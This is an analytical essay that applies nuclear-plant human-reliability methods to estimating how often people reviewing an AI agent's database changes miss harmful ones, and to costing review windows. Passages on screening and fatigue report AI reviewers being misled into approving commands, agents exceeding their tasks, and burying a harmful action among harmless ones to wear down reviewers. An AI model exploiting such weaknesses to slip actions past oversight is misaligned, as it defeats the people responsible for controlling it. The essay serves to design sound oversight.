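The clearest evidence about misleading information comes from a research simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* compares the performance of 14 crews there with predictions that 13 teams of analysts made without knowing the results. The crews faced a simple and a complicated version of each of two accidents. In the simple version of a steam generator tube rupture, every crew identified and isolated the damaged generator in time. In the complicated version, the radiation readings that would normally help locate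 the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed the same task.

More time might not have helped crews in the complicated version of the other accident, a loss of feedwater. Crews had to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry, but two of the three water-level readings were wrong. The investigators judged that a crew that recognised the need for cooling had enough time to start it. Some crews watched the levels without realising they were abnormal, because they were absorbed in a procedure for restoring the feedwater.

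Every crew that missed this deadline still started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. The extra time helped them, probably because changing plant conditions gave them new information. A database reviewer rereading a held change gets no new information unless they run a test or ask someone, so a longer hold may help them less.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, combined the Halden results with those of nine crews in a Korean digital control room. Their data include pairs of tasks for which crews had the same time but very different success:

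| Time available for diagnosis | Crews failing the harder task | Crews failing the easier task | Swain's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | All | 0 of 7 | 25% to 46% |
| 32 minutes | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Under 0.1% |
| 100 minutes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 7 | Under 0.01% |

The nine crews that failed with 100 minutes available had no procedure for the task, no indicator to alert them and no training in it. Kim and colleagues also describe two crews that failed only because they ran out of time, on tasks that allowed between 10 and 30 minutes. Both understood the situation correctly, but one worked slowly and the other got into an unrelated discussion.

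Kim and colleagues then used the data to update Swain's curve by Bayesian inference, which combines an earlier estimate with new evidence. At 20 minutes, the median failure probability rose from 1% to 2.3%. At 100 minutes, it stayed at about 7 in 100,000, even though every crew had failed one of the tasks, because the team had first adjusted the failure rates to what they would expect under ordinary conditions. The adjustment is defensible, since Swain's median is meant for ordinary conditions, but it makes the updated curve dangerous to use alone. With a 100-minute window, the curve would give the database reviewer a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 whether or not the display showed what the change would delete.

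### How well analysts predicted the failures

Several teams in the Halden study gave low failure probabilities to the tasks that crews found hardest. The NRC reports that no method was consistently too high or too low, and it warns against relying on any method to produce safe overestimates for screening. These findings are compatible with the Pacific Northwest result, in which ASEP was too pessimistic by a factor of two, because the operators in those examinations failed only about 1% of their tasks, while the Halden researchers had designed some scenarios to be difficult. A method can overestimate failure on average and still give an estimate that is far too low for a harmful change that looks routine.

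A smaller study tested whether analysts using the same method would agree. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted the performance of crews at an American plant. Two teams used ASEP, and two combined HCR/ORE with EPRI's cause-based decision trees. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two tasks with usable data.

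The methods that used time-reliability curves had some success. Most teams in the study ranked the tasks roughly by difficulty, and pairs of teams using ASEP or the EPRI methods agreed more closely than those using SPAR-H. But many teams underestimated the hardest task. Liao and colleagues conclude that methods that rely heavily on these curves are "poorly equipped" to deal with difficulties in operators' thinking. Some analysts tried to compensate by using their own experience to adjust the results, which made the estimates less consistent.

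Small disagreements about the time window also led to large differences in the estimates. Analysts had to decide which procedure steps to count, how long each would take and how much to allow for distractions.

With so few crews, these comparisons are much better at exposing bad estimates than at confirming good ones. If a method gives a task a 1% chance of failure and all four crews fail it, the estimate is almost certainly too low. If all four succeed, the true chance of failure could still be as high as about 50%.

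## Adding the errors that more time does not remove

The database reviewer's 6.3% chance of failure includes only late reviews, because HCR/ORE, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, "essentially assumes that diagnosis will not fail given enough time". But in Jung's count of unsafe acts by Korean crews, wrong diagnoses outnumbered late ones by 11 to 4.

A better estimate needs a second number, the miss floor, which is the share of harmful actions a reviewer would approve however much time they had. Early users of the curves knew that the far end was not credible, but they used crude cut-offs to deal with it. Dougherty (1993) recounts in *Context and human reliability analysis* that Wreathall stopped his curve at a "least credible value" such as 0.00001, while Dougherty and Fragola often stopped theirs at one or two hours. These cut-offs prevent absurdly low answers, but they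 do not estimate how often people reach the wrong conclusion. If a reviewer misjudges one harmful change in five, the true floor is 20,000 times Wreathall's.

### Estimating failure from its causes

EPRI's cause-based decision trees, which complement HCR/ORE when time windows are long, estimate the probability of such errors. The analyst answers questions about the task, such as whether the display is clear or the training adequate, and the answers lead through a tree to a failure probability. There are eight trees, four about the information operators receive and four about their written procedures. The right-hand column below gives an invented equivalent of each for the database.

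| What can go wrong | Equivalent in reviewing a database change |
|---|---|
| The information is not available | The screen does not show whether the change will run on the live database |
| Nobody attends to it | A reviewer with a full queue never opens the list of affected tables |
| Somebody misreads or miscommunicates it | The reviewer confuses two tables with similar names |
| It is misleading | The agent's summary describes a deletion as a clean-up |
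| The person skips a step in the procedure | The reviewer forgets to check for a recent backup |
| The person misinterprets an instruction | "Check affected data" leads the reviewer to count rows without looking at them |
| The person gets the logic wrong | The reviewer misreads a rule containing "unless" and "not" |
| The person deliberately departs from the procedure | The reviewer thinks the checklist is useless and ignores it |

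The analyst adds the eight probabilities, assuming the causes are independent. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of being misled by the summary, a 6% chance of overlooking the affected tables and a 5% chance of skipping the backup check, the sum is 21%. The analyst then reduces this figure to account for recovery, the chance that the reviewer or a colleague later catches the mistake, and adds the probability of a slip in carrying out the response.

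Unlike a time-reliability curve, the trees show the company what to fix, such as a misleading summary or a confusing rule. Their probabilities are less convincing, because EPRI adapted them from Swain's Handbook, which had little data on errors of interpretation.

The trees account for time only through recovery, so they leave out the reviewer who is still reading when the hold ends. That omission is reasonable when a crew has hours. With a 10-minute window and a 4-minute median, running out of time and making an error that more time would not remove are both likely enough to matter, and an analyst who uses either method alone will miss one of them.

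### A time part and a cognitive part

The US regulator's newer framework counts both. NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published in 2021, calculates the human error probability as

P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Pc is the probability that people fail even with enough time. They may miss the information, misunderstand it, decide wrongly or carry out the decision badly. The formula combines Pt and Pc the same way Weston and colleagues combined failures of diagnosis and execution.

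For the database reviewer, Pt is 0.063. If we use an illustrative miss floor of 0.2 as Pc, then P is 1 − 0.937 × 0.8, or about 0.25. If the agent proposes twenty harmful changes a year, the company should expect five to go live, instead of the one or two expected from late reviews alone. About one of the five would result from a late review and nearly four from wrong approvals. Pc also includes slips in carrying out the decision, and a 1% chance of making an error while cancelling a change would raise the total to 26%.

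The analyst builds Pc from smaller parts. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for control-room crews. It lists the ways a crew can fail and gives a decision tree for each, with probabilities estimated by a panel of experts. Several of these failures would be familiar to code reviewers, such as dismissing critical data, stopping data collection too soon, or choosing an inappropriate strategy. IDHEAS-G combines such probabilities by multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure and subtracting the result from one, so the 10%, 6% and 5% in the earlier example give 19.6%, slightly less than EPRI's simple sum.

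According to NRC, missing or unreliable information, a very complex task, or an unfamiliar situation can each raise the probability of error to 1 on its own. If the review screen hides what a change will delete, the miss floor could be close to 1 whether the hold lasts ten minutes or a day.

The framework also separates a shortage of time from a feeling of pressure. If a reviewer needs 12 minutes and has 10, the shortage raises Pt. If the reviewer needs only 4 of those 10 minutes but hurries because six more changes are waiting, the pressure raises Pc. Overloading reviewers can therefore raise a company's miss floor even if no hold ever expires.

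IDHEAS-G treats Pt and Pc as independent. This is doubtful, because a change that takes a long time to understand is probably also easy to misunderstand. For the database this makes little difference. The total would be 20% if late reviews and misjudgements always fell on the same changes, and 26.3% if they never did. The total assuming independence is near the upper end of that range.

### Calculating Pt from two distributions

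HCR/ORE takes a single figure for the time window. In IDHEAS-G the window can vary as well as the response time, and Pt is the chance that a randomly chosen response time is longer than a randomly chosen window:

Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

Here F(t) is the probability that the reviewer has finished by time t, so 1 − F(t) is the time-reliability curve. The function g(t) describes how likely each window is. The calculation extends the earlier average over a 10-minute and a 2-minute window to any number of windows, each weighted by how often it occurs.

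The database window ran from 7 to 10 minutes once notification and cancelling times could vary. Suppose 7, 8, 9 and 10 minutes are equally likely, with the usual median of 4 minutes and sigma of 0.6:

| Window | How often it occurs | Chance of running out of time | Contribution to Pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 25% | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| 8 minutes | 25% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| 9 minutes | 25% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
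| 10 minutes | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| **Total** | | | **11.3%** |

Pt is 11.3%, and with a miss floor of 20% the overall failure probability is 29%. Reading the curve once, at the average window of 8.5 minutes, would give a lower Pt of 10.5%.

If the window is also lognormal, there is a shortcut. Write m and s for the median and sigma of the response time, and M and S for those of the window:

Pt = 1 − Φ[ln(M/m) / √(s² + S²)]

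This would suit the reviewer watching a migration that might fill the disk, where no timer sets the deadline. If the median time before the disk fills is 10 minutes and S is 0.3, Pt rises from 6.3% to 8.6%. When the window is fixed, as in an NRC example with 60 seconds available, the analyst only has to read one curve at that time.

Finding the distributions is harder than doing the calculation. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on estimating them from research data and expert judgement. A company has an advantage here because its software can log when each change arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer decided.

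### The speed-accuracy curve

Experimental psychologists have found a similar curve in studies of memory. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words, see a test word, and must say whether it was on the list as soon as they hear a tone. The experimenter varies the delay between the word and the tone. People who must answer almost immediately are guessing. Accuracy climbs steeply as the delay grows, then levels off, usually below perfect, because someone who never memorised a word will not recognise it by thinking for longer.

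A common formula for this curve is

accuracy at time t = ceiling × (1 − exp[−rate × (t − onset)])

for times after the onset, and zero before it. The onset is the moment when accuracy first rises above guessing. The rate sets how quickly it climbs from there, and the ceiling is the level it approaches however long the person has.

For AI review, accuracy can be measured as the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches, and the miss floor is 1 minus the ceiling. An onset of 2 minutes and a rate of 0.345 per minute reproduce the database reviewer's 4-minute median and 6.3% chance of running out of time at 10 minutes. With a ceiling of 0.8, the reviewer catches 40% of harmful changes within 4 minutes and 75% within 10. The 25% still missed at 10 minutes matches the two-part formula, because the ceiling corresponds to 1 − Pc and the bracket to 1 − Pt.

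Psychologists usually score accuracy with a measure called d-prime, which, unlike the miss floor, takes account of false alarms as well as misses. A reviewer who blocks every change has a miss floor of zero but is useless. A company that reports its miss floor should therefore also report how many harmless changes its reviewers block.

### How the floor changes the value of a longer hold

The floor has little effect on the estimate for short windows but makes up most of it for long ones. The table uses the HCR/ORE curve with a median of 4 minutes and a sigma of 0.6.

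| Time window | Late reviews only | With a miss floor of 0.2 | Harmful changes going live, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 88% | 90% | 18 |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 60% | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 6.3% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.04% | 20.0% | 4.0 |

Doubling the review window from 10 to 20 minutes would prevent about one harmful change a year, and extending it further would never bring the failure probability below 20%. Halving the miss floor while keeping the 10-minute window would prevent about two a year. The floor therefore also limits how much delay a company should accept to give reviewers more time.

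These figures assume that changes proceed when the review times out. If changes are blocked instead, a harmful change can get through only if a reviewer wrongly approves it. This has probability (1 − Pt) × Pc, or 18.7% with a 10-minute window. Extending the window to 30 minutes would raise it to almost 20%, because some reviewers who would have timed out would instead finish and wrongly approve the change. When the default is to block, a longer window helps harmless changes get through but does not protect against harmful ones.

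A longer hold could still help if reviewers used the extra time to catch their own mistakes. EPRI's method treats recovery as likely when there is enough time, but NRC, citing experimental studies, writes that having far more time than a task requires does not reduce error rates. An analyst may take credit for recovery only if the mistake can still be corrected, something alerts people to it early enough, and somebody is free to respond.

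A held change that has not yet run meets the condition about going back, but it meets the condition about an alert only if new information arrives. A second reviewer might raise the alert, but IDHEAS-G warns that recovery is less likely when it relies on the same context as the original error. Two people reading the same misleading summary could easily make the same mistake.

### What people miss without a deadline

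Recent experiments suggest that a floor of 0.2 could be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They moved on to the next task once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

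Of 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, participants left 43 in the code, or 61%. They had noticed four of these but failed to fix them. A database reviewer only has to notice a problem to cancel the change, so the more relevant miss rate is 39 out of 71, or 55%. If the database reviewer missed 55% of problems regardless of the time available, their failure probability at 10 minutes would be 58%.

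The researchers traced how each of the 39 misses happened. In 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not there, and in the last 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it. One defect made the code for totalling a member's charges ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but a test with a cancelled charge would have looked fine.

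Participants also did not know when they needed to look harder. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. If a company let reviewers ask for more time when they felt unsure, those about to approve a harmful change would rarely ask.

The 55% figure is unsuitable for direct use in a risk model because the tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and some participants said the stakes felt low. The participants were also trying to finish a feature, whereas a reviewer's only job is to look for harm. Results varied widely with the defect, with participants fixing 75% of the errors in the charges task and 8% in another. They also varied with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers.

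Doctors checking AI-written text have done no better. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the drafts that contained them. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt inadequately with the errors, which implies a sample of about 20. Some of the physicians may have been hurrying, so two-thirds is better treated as an upper limit on their miss floor than as an estimate of it.

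### Telling a miss floor from a slow curve

A reviewer who misses a quarter of harmful changes when given 10 minutes may have a miss floor or may just be slow, and both explanations can fit the same data. In the example below, one reviewer has the usual median of 4 minutes, a sigma of 0.6 and a miss floor of 0.2. The other has no miss floor, a median of 5.1 minutes and a sigma of 0.99.

| Time window | Missed, with a floor of 0.2 | Missed, slow curve without a floor |
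|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 25% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 20% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 4% |
| 60 minutes | 20% | 0.6% |

The company could not tell these reviewers apart with tests at 4 and 10 minutes, however many it ran. It would have to test windows several times longer than the median and see whether the miss rate levels off or keeps falling. At 20 minutes, about 60 harmful test changes would usually be enough to tell a 20% miss rate from an 8% one.

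Recording how each miss happened is quicker. If the hold expired while the reviewer was still working, more time might have helped. If the reviewer approved the change with six minutes left, a longer hold would probably have made no difference. Approvals in the last few seconds are ambiguous, because the reviewer may have been guessing to beat the timer.

Combining different kinds of change in one curve can create a false floor. Suppose reviewers catch every deleted table within 10 minutes but typically need an hour to catch a subtle permission change. If a fifth of the harmful changes are subtle permission changes, the combined miss rate will level off near 20% between 10 and 20 minutes and start falling again later. The company should plot each type separately before concluding that more time is useless.

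Early approvals raise a harder problem, which the coding experiment illustrates. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Dissanayake and colleagues timed whole tasks, so the 10.8 minutes include time spent fixing the defect, and the five-minute difference does not measure how much longer the other participants needed to find it. The participants who missed defects also chose to stop, so a later deadline would not have made them continue.

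The company could test whether more checking would help by assigning minimum review times at random and comparing the miss rates. If reviewers who must spend 10 minutes on a change catch no more than those who must spend 5, the problem is how they check, which can improve without a longer hold. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but more of their checks exposed the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain.

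## Using a curve to set and cost the review time

Holding database changes longer lets reviewers catch more of the harmful ones, but it also delays the harmless ones, and nearly all changes are harmless. To choose a time window, the company has to express both effects in money. With the illustrative costs used here, the best window is about 10 minutes, and it is cheaper to let very low-risk changes through without review.

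### The cost of holding one action

For a window of t minutes, the expected cost of each action is

expected cost = c × t + H × Pmiss(t)

Here c is the cost of holding the action for a minute, such as the agent's idle time and delays to work that depends on the action. H is the expected harm if nobody reviews the action, which is the chance that it is harmful multiplied by the size of the harm. Pmiss(t) is the probability that a harmful action gets past a reviewer who has t minutes, taken from the time-reliability curve.

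Engineers have long used the same trade-off between speed and accuracy to set the pace of factory inspection. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies with similar results for different products, and gives a method for finding the most economical speed and the number of inspectors needed. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives the best speed from a model of how inspectors search for several types of fault. In psychology, *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* (2014) adds a person's error rate to their average response time multiplied by a cost of time. These papers are precedents for the form of the calculation, but they give no values for AI review.

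Suppose that holding a database change costs $2 a minute and that one change in 1,000 causes $100,000 of harm, so H is $100. The HCR/ORE formula gives Pmiss using the reviewer's median of 4 minutes and sigma of 0.6. All these inputs are invented. The calculation at first leaves out the miss floor and the two minutes for notification and cancelling.

The company should lengthen the window for as long as an extra minute saves more expected harm than it costs. Going from 9 to 10 minutes lowers the miss probability from 8.8% to 6.3%, which saves about $2.50 for $2. Going from 10 to 11 minutes lowers it to 4.6%, which saves only about $1.75. The best window, t*, is where the two are equal, and for a lognormal curve with median m it has an exact formula:

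t* = m × exp[−sigma² + sigma × √(sigma² + 2K)], where K = ln[H / (c × m × sigma × √(2π))]

For the database, K is 2.12 and t* is 10.1 minutes. About 6% of harmful changes get through. The hold costs $20 per change and the remaining expected harm is $6, for a total of about $26, compared with $100 for no review.

| Time window | Cost of the hold | Expected harm | Total | Total with a miss floor of 0.2 |
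|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 minute | $2 | $99 | $101 | $101 |
| 4 minutes | $8 | $50 | $58 | $68 |
| 10.1 minutes | $20 | $6 | $26 | $45 |
| 20 minutes | $40 | $0.37 | $40 | $60 |
| 30 minutes | $60 | $0.04 | $60 | $80 |

Any window from 8 to 13 minutes costs at most about $2 more than the best one, so the exact length matters little in that range. The best window grows slowly with the stakes, and would be 17 minutes if H were $1,000 and 26 minutes if H were $10,000.

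The formula includes the cost of the whole window because the hold has a fixed length. If the software instead applied each change as soon as the reviewer approved it, the average hold would fall to 4.6 minutes with the same 10.1-minute limit, and the total cost would fall to about $15. Raising the limit would then add little to the total, since only slow reviews would use the extra time. However, reviewers would feel more pressure to hurry, which can raise the miss floor.

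### When review costs more than it saves

When H is low enough, no review window is worth its cost, and the cheapest policy is to let the change through. For the database, the break-even point is about $15.50 of expected harm per change. At that point, the best window is 4.9 minutes, which costs $9.80 and prevents $9.80 of harm. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* sets out a similar rule for machinery, based on the penalty costs and the likelihood that an inspection detects an existing failure.

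The formula for t* can give a positive review time even when skipping review would cost less. If H is $14, it gives 4.5 minutes, but the total cost is then $14.91. The analyst should always compare the total cost at t* with the cost of no review.

A very short review can be worse than no review, even when the stakes are well above the break-even point. With H at $100, a one-minute window costs $2 and prevents about $1 of harm, because almost nobody finishes that quickly. The window has to be longer than about 75 seconds to prevent more harm than it costs.

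Putting back the two fixed minutes adds $4 to the cost of each change. The best window stays at 10.1 minutes because the $4 is the same for every window, but the break-even point rises to about $21. The reviewer's pay has much the same effect, because the time it takes to read a change hardly depends on the length of the hold.

With a miss floor of 0.2, extra time can prevent only 80% of the harm, so the analyst calculates the best window using $80 instead of $100. That window is about 9.5 minutes, and the break-even point rises to about $19.40. The total cost is $45, including $20 for the harm that extra time can't prevent.

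The miss floor could be much higher for reviewers who approve changes out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the actions of the company's agent during a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. If the remaining 86.4% were a miss floor, review could save at most $13.60 of the $100. That is below the $15.50 break-even point, so no review window would be worth its cost.

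This is a pessimistic test of the database case. The testers were not working on their own projects and did not have ten minutes to study a single command, so the result measures how people click through prompts rather than how well they can review. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own automatic check. But a company that adds a hold without changing how its reviewers work could end up with the delay and very little protection.

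### Alternatives when the window is only seconds

If a change runs as soon as the agent submits it, the reviewer has about 2 seconds, so Pmiss is almost 1 and the expected cost is close to the full $100. A hold increases t, which lowers Pmiss. Other arrangements change other terms in the formula.

| Arrangement | What it changes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | Pmiss falls as t grows | c × t on every action |
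| Block by default | Late reviews no longer count towards Pmiss | The cost of stopping harmless actions |
| Review a sample | c × t applies only to the sample | The full H on every action outside it |
| Review afterwards, with rollback | c × t disappears and the harm in H is smaller | Damage while a bad change is live |
| Screen automatically | Fewer actions incur c × t, and H is higher for those that do | Harm that the screening misses |

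If B is the cost of stopping a change that should have gone ahead, changing the timeout default from "proceed" to "block" saves about Pt × (H − B) per change, where Pt is again the chance of running out of time. Blocking is therefore cheaper, whatever the window, if stopping a typical change costs less than the $100 of expected harm from letting it through unreviewed. With a 2-second window, though, the software would block almost everything and the agent would get almost nothing done.

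Reviewing a random sample is never the cheapest option if all changes carry the same risk. Holding a random half of the database changes would cost $63 on average, halfway between $26 and $100. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a simpler formula, in which it is best to review everything if the harm exceeds the cost of review and nothing otherwise. Partial review can be best when errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews either. In one of the paper's examples, expected harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The formula assigns no harm to reviewed actions, so it overstates what review can achieve.

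A targeted sample makes more sense because some changes are riskier than others. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues for concentrating review where it improves results most, since a reviewer who rechecks reliable work has less time for fragile work. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) applies the idea to long tasks, choosing which stages to review to minimise review costs plus the loss from work that departs from what the person wanted.

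Reviewing afterwards lets the agent keep working. In the earlier rollback example, the reviewer sees a change after 6 hours and restoring the data takes another 2. Suppose a harmful change does $2,000 of damage in each of those 8 hours, and the reviewer misses one in five harmful changes, each of which does the full $100,000 of damage. The expected cost per change is 0.001 × (0.8 × $16,000 + 0.2 × $100,000), or about $33, compared with $45 for the hold. The hold would be cheaper if the damage were more than about $3,900 an hour.

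Many agent actions appear suitable for this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because an AI model classified each action in isolation. At that rate, a company would hold about 80 of every 10,000 actions its agents take.

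A rollback may not repair the damage even when the action itself can be reversed. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after being restored. They also warn that a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect elsewhere, including payments. The company would have to correct the agent's instructions as well as restore the database.

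### Automatic screening

Screening reduces the number of actions that people have to review, so it can help even when reviewers are slow. OpenAI uses it for its coding agent, Codex, which works in a restricted area called a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 needed approval, and a separate AI agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found safer alternatives to four of the rejected actions, which left three for a person to review. At the database reviewer's average of 4.8 minutes per review, a person would need about 58 hours to review all 720 actions and about 14 minutes to review three.

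The person in this arrangement sees only the actions that the screening rejects, so they cannot catch a harmful action that it approves. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewing agent rejected 90.3% of actions in which Codex had gone dangerously beyond its task. Trębacz and colleagues caution that people have misled the agent into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

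How strictly to screen depends on who deals with the rejections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. The first stage, which is fast and deliberately cautious, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones that an agent had attempted in real work. The second stage, which examines the flagged actions more carefully, reduced wrong rejections to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

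Suppose the database company used a filter as good as the first stage and sent everything it flagged to the reviewer. The reviewer would see about 86 of every 1,000 changes. About one in 92 flagged changes would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all changes, which raises H for the flagged changes to about $1,090 and the best window to 17.5 minutes. Averaged over all 1,000 changes, the cost per change would be $3.00 for the hold, $0.65 for harm the reviewer misses and $6.60 for harm the filter misses. The total is about $10, compared with $26 for holding everything. With a miss floor of 0.2, the totals are $29 and $45.

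The filter saves money here even though it adds misses. A harmful change now gets through if either the filter or the reviewer misses it. A company can instead have both check every change and let either one block it, so that a harmful change gets through only if both miss it. This adds protection but saves the reviewer no work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI system that finds 70% would together miss 6% if their misses were independent.

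In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143, including 137 that the check also blocked. If either could block a command, 943 would have been stopped. If the check had only chosen which commands to show the testers, and the testers had made the final decision, 137 would have been stopped.

The check's misses and the testers' misses in that test were not quite independent. If they had been, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed. A person added after the check would therefore have caught a smaller share of the missed commands than the testers' overall rejection rate suggests.

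Reviewers who see fewer changes may also lose the skill to judge them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving some decisions to people to maintain their skills and engagement.

### From one action to a day's work

The company multiplies the cost per change by the number of changes to get the total cost. If one change in 1,000 is harmful and there are twenty harmful changes a year, there are 20,000 changes a year, or about 55 a day. The expected cost is about $1,450 a day with the best window, compared with $5,500 with no review. A miss floor of 0.2 raises the expected cost with review to about $2,500 a day.

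The review process also needs enough reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage of actions to escalate is an operating policy only if it comes with an expected number of cases for people to review. For the database, 55 reviews a day, averaging 4.8 minutes each, take 4.4 hours. One person could do this, but not if the number of changes doubled.

For an agent that takes many steps in each task, *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates how many times the agent is expected to reach each decision point that requires a person. It multiplies that number by the extra cost of asking a person, then adds a penalty for errors the agent makes alone. A decision with a low cost per review can still have a high total cost if the agent returns to it repeatedly.

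Simple multiplication assumes that Pmiss stays the same as the volume grows. But queues leave less time to review later changes, and reviewers may pay less attention. In Anthropic's test, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the effect of fatigue on a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. An automatic guard scores 125 deliberately difficult actions and decides which to send to the reviewer. Sending all of them lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the 64% it scores as riskiest lets 42% through. The guard misses some dangerous actions in the second case, but the reviewer is less tired when the others arrive.

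An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a harmful action among harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time if the guard sends most routine actions for review. If the guard sends about a quarter of them, the attack fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so a company should not use these figures to set its limits. But they show how reviewing everything could be less safe than reviewing less, which a fixed Pmiss cannot represent.

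One reviewer's misses are also correlated. A gap in the reviewer's knowledge affects the review of every change that requires that knowledge, and a bad afternoon affects the review of everything in the queue. An agent may also repeat a mistake with the same misleading summary.

Correlated misses leave the expected cost unchanged but make a very bad year more likely. With a 10-minute window and a miss floor of 0.2, an average of five of the twenty harmful changes go live each year and do $500,000 of harm. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about 1.4%. At the opposite extreme, if all twenty changes had the same flaw and the reviewer missed either all of them or none, there would be a 25% chance of $2 million of harm. Giving some of the changes to a second reviewer with different training could reduce that risk, even if both reviewers have the same average miss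 rate.

### Objections to the calculation

The most serious objection is that the company probably doesn't know how often its agent proposes harmful changes. If the true rate is one in 10,000, H is $10, and no review is worthwhile. If it is one in 100, H is $1,000 and the best window is 17 minutes. Using the 10.1-minute window in either case would cost about twice as much as the best policy.

Testing the agent before deployment may not settle the question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that testing long sequences of actions thoroughly is too expensive for most companies. Published figures may not help either. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those with its automatic check. Because the sessions were already flagged, these percentages would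 greatly overstate the rate in ordinary work. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the difference might partly reflect the kinds of work they did.

The company can make its own estimate by auditing past changes, but ruling out a rare harm takes many audits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q audits without an error before claiming that a task needs no review, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. The database's break-even point of $15.50 corresponds to one harmful change in about 6,450. The company would therefore need about 19,400 audits without an error, nearly a year's worth of changes, to justify letting every change through without review.

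A wrong estimate of the harm rate can also affect the quality of review. In an experiment in the same paper, a prompt stated how often drafts contained errors. When it gave the rate as 3% and the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it gave the true rate, the reviewer checked something in all 40. If the company underestimated H and told its reviewers that harmful changes were extremely rare, it might also raise Pmiss.

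A second objection is that the formula gives too little protection against catastrophes. A one-in-ten-million chance of a $1 billion loss adds $100 to H, as much as all the ordinary harm in the example, but extends the window only from 10.1 to 12.1 minutes. No realistic audit would detect so small a chance. The extra two minutes are plainly inadequate for a company that could not survive the loss, because savings on thousands of other changes can't make up for one that ruins it. Expected cost is a reasonable guide for losses the company can absorb. For larger losses, the company should remove the agent's ability to cause them, for instance by keeping backups that the agent cannot delete.

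The formula also leaves out false rejections, the harmless changes that reviewers cancel. Because harmless changes are so much more common, a reviewer who wrongly cancels 1% of them stops ten for every harmful change the agent proposes. If each wrong cancellation costs $200, a 1% rate adds about $2 per change, and a 10% rate would add about $20, as much as the hold itself.

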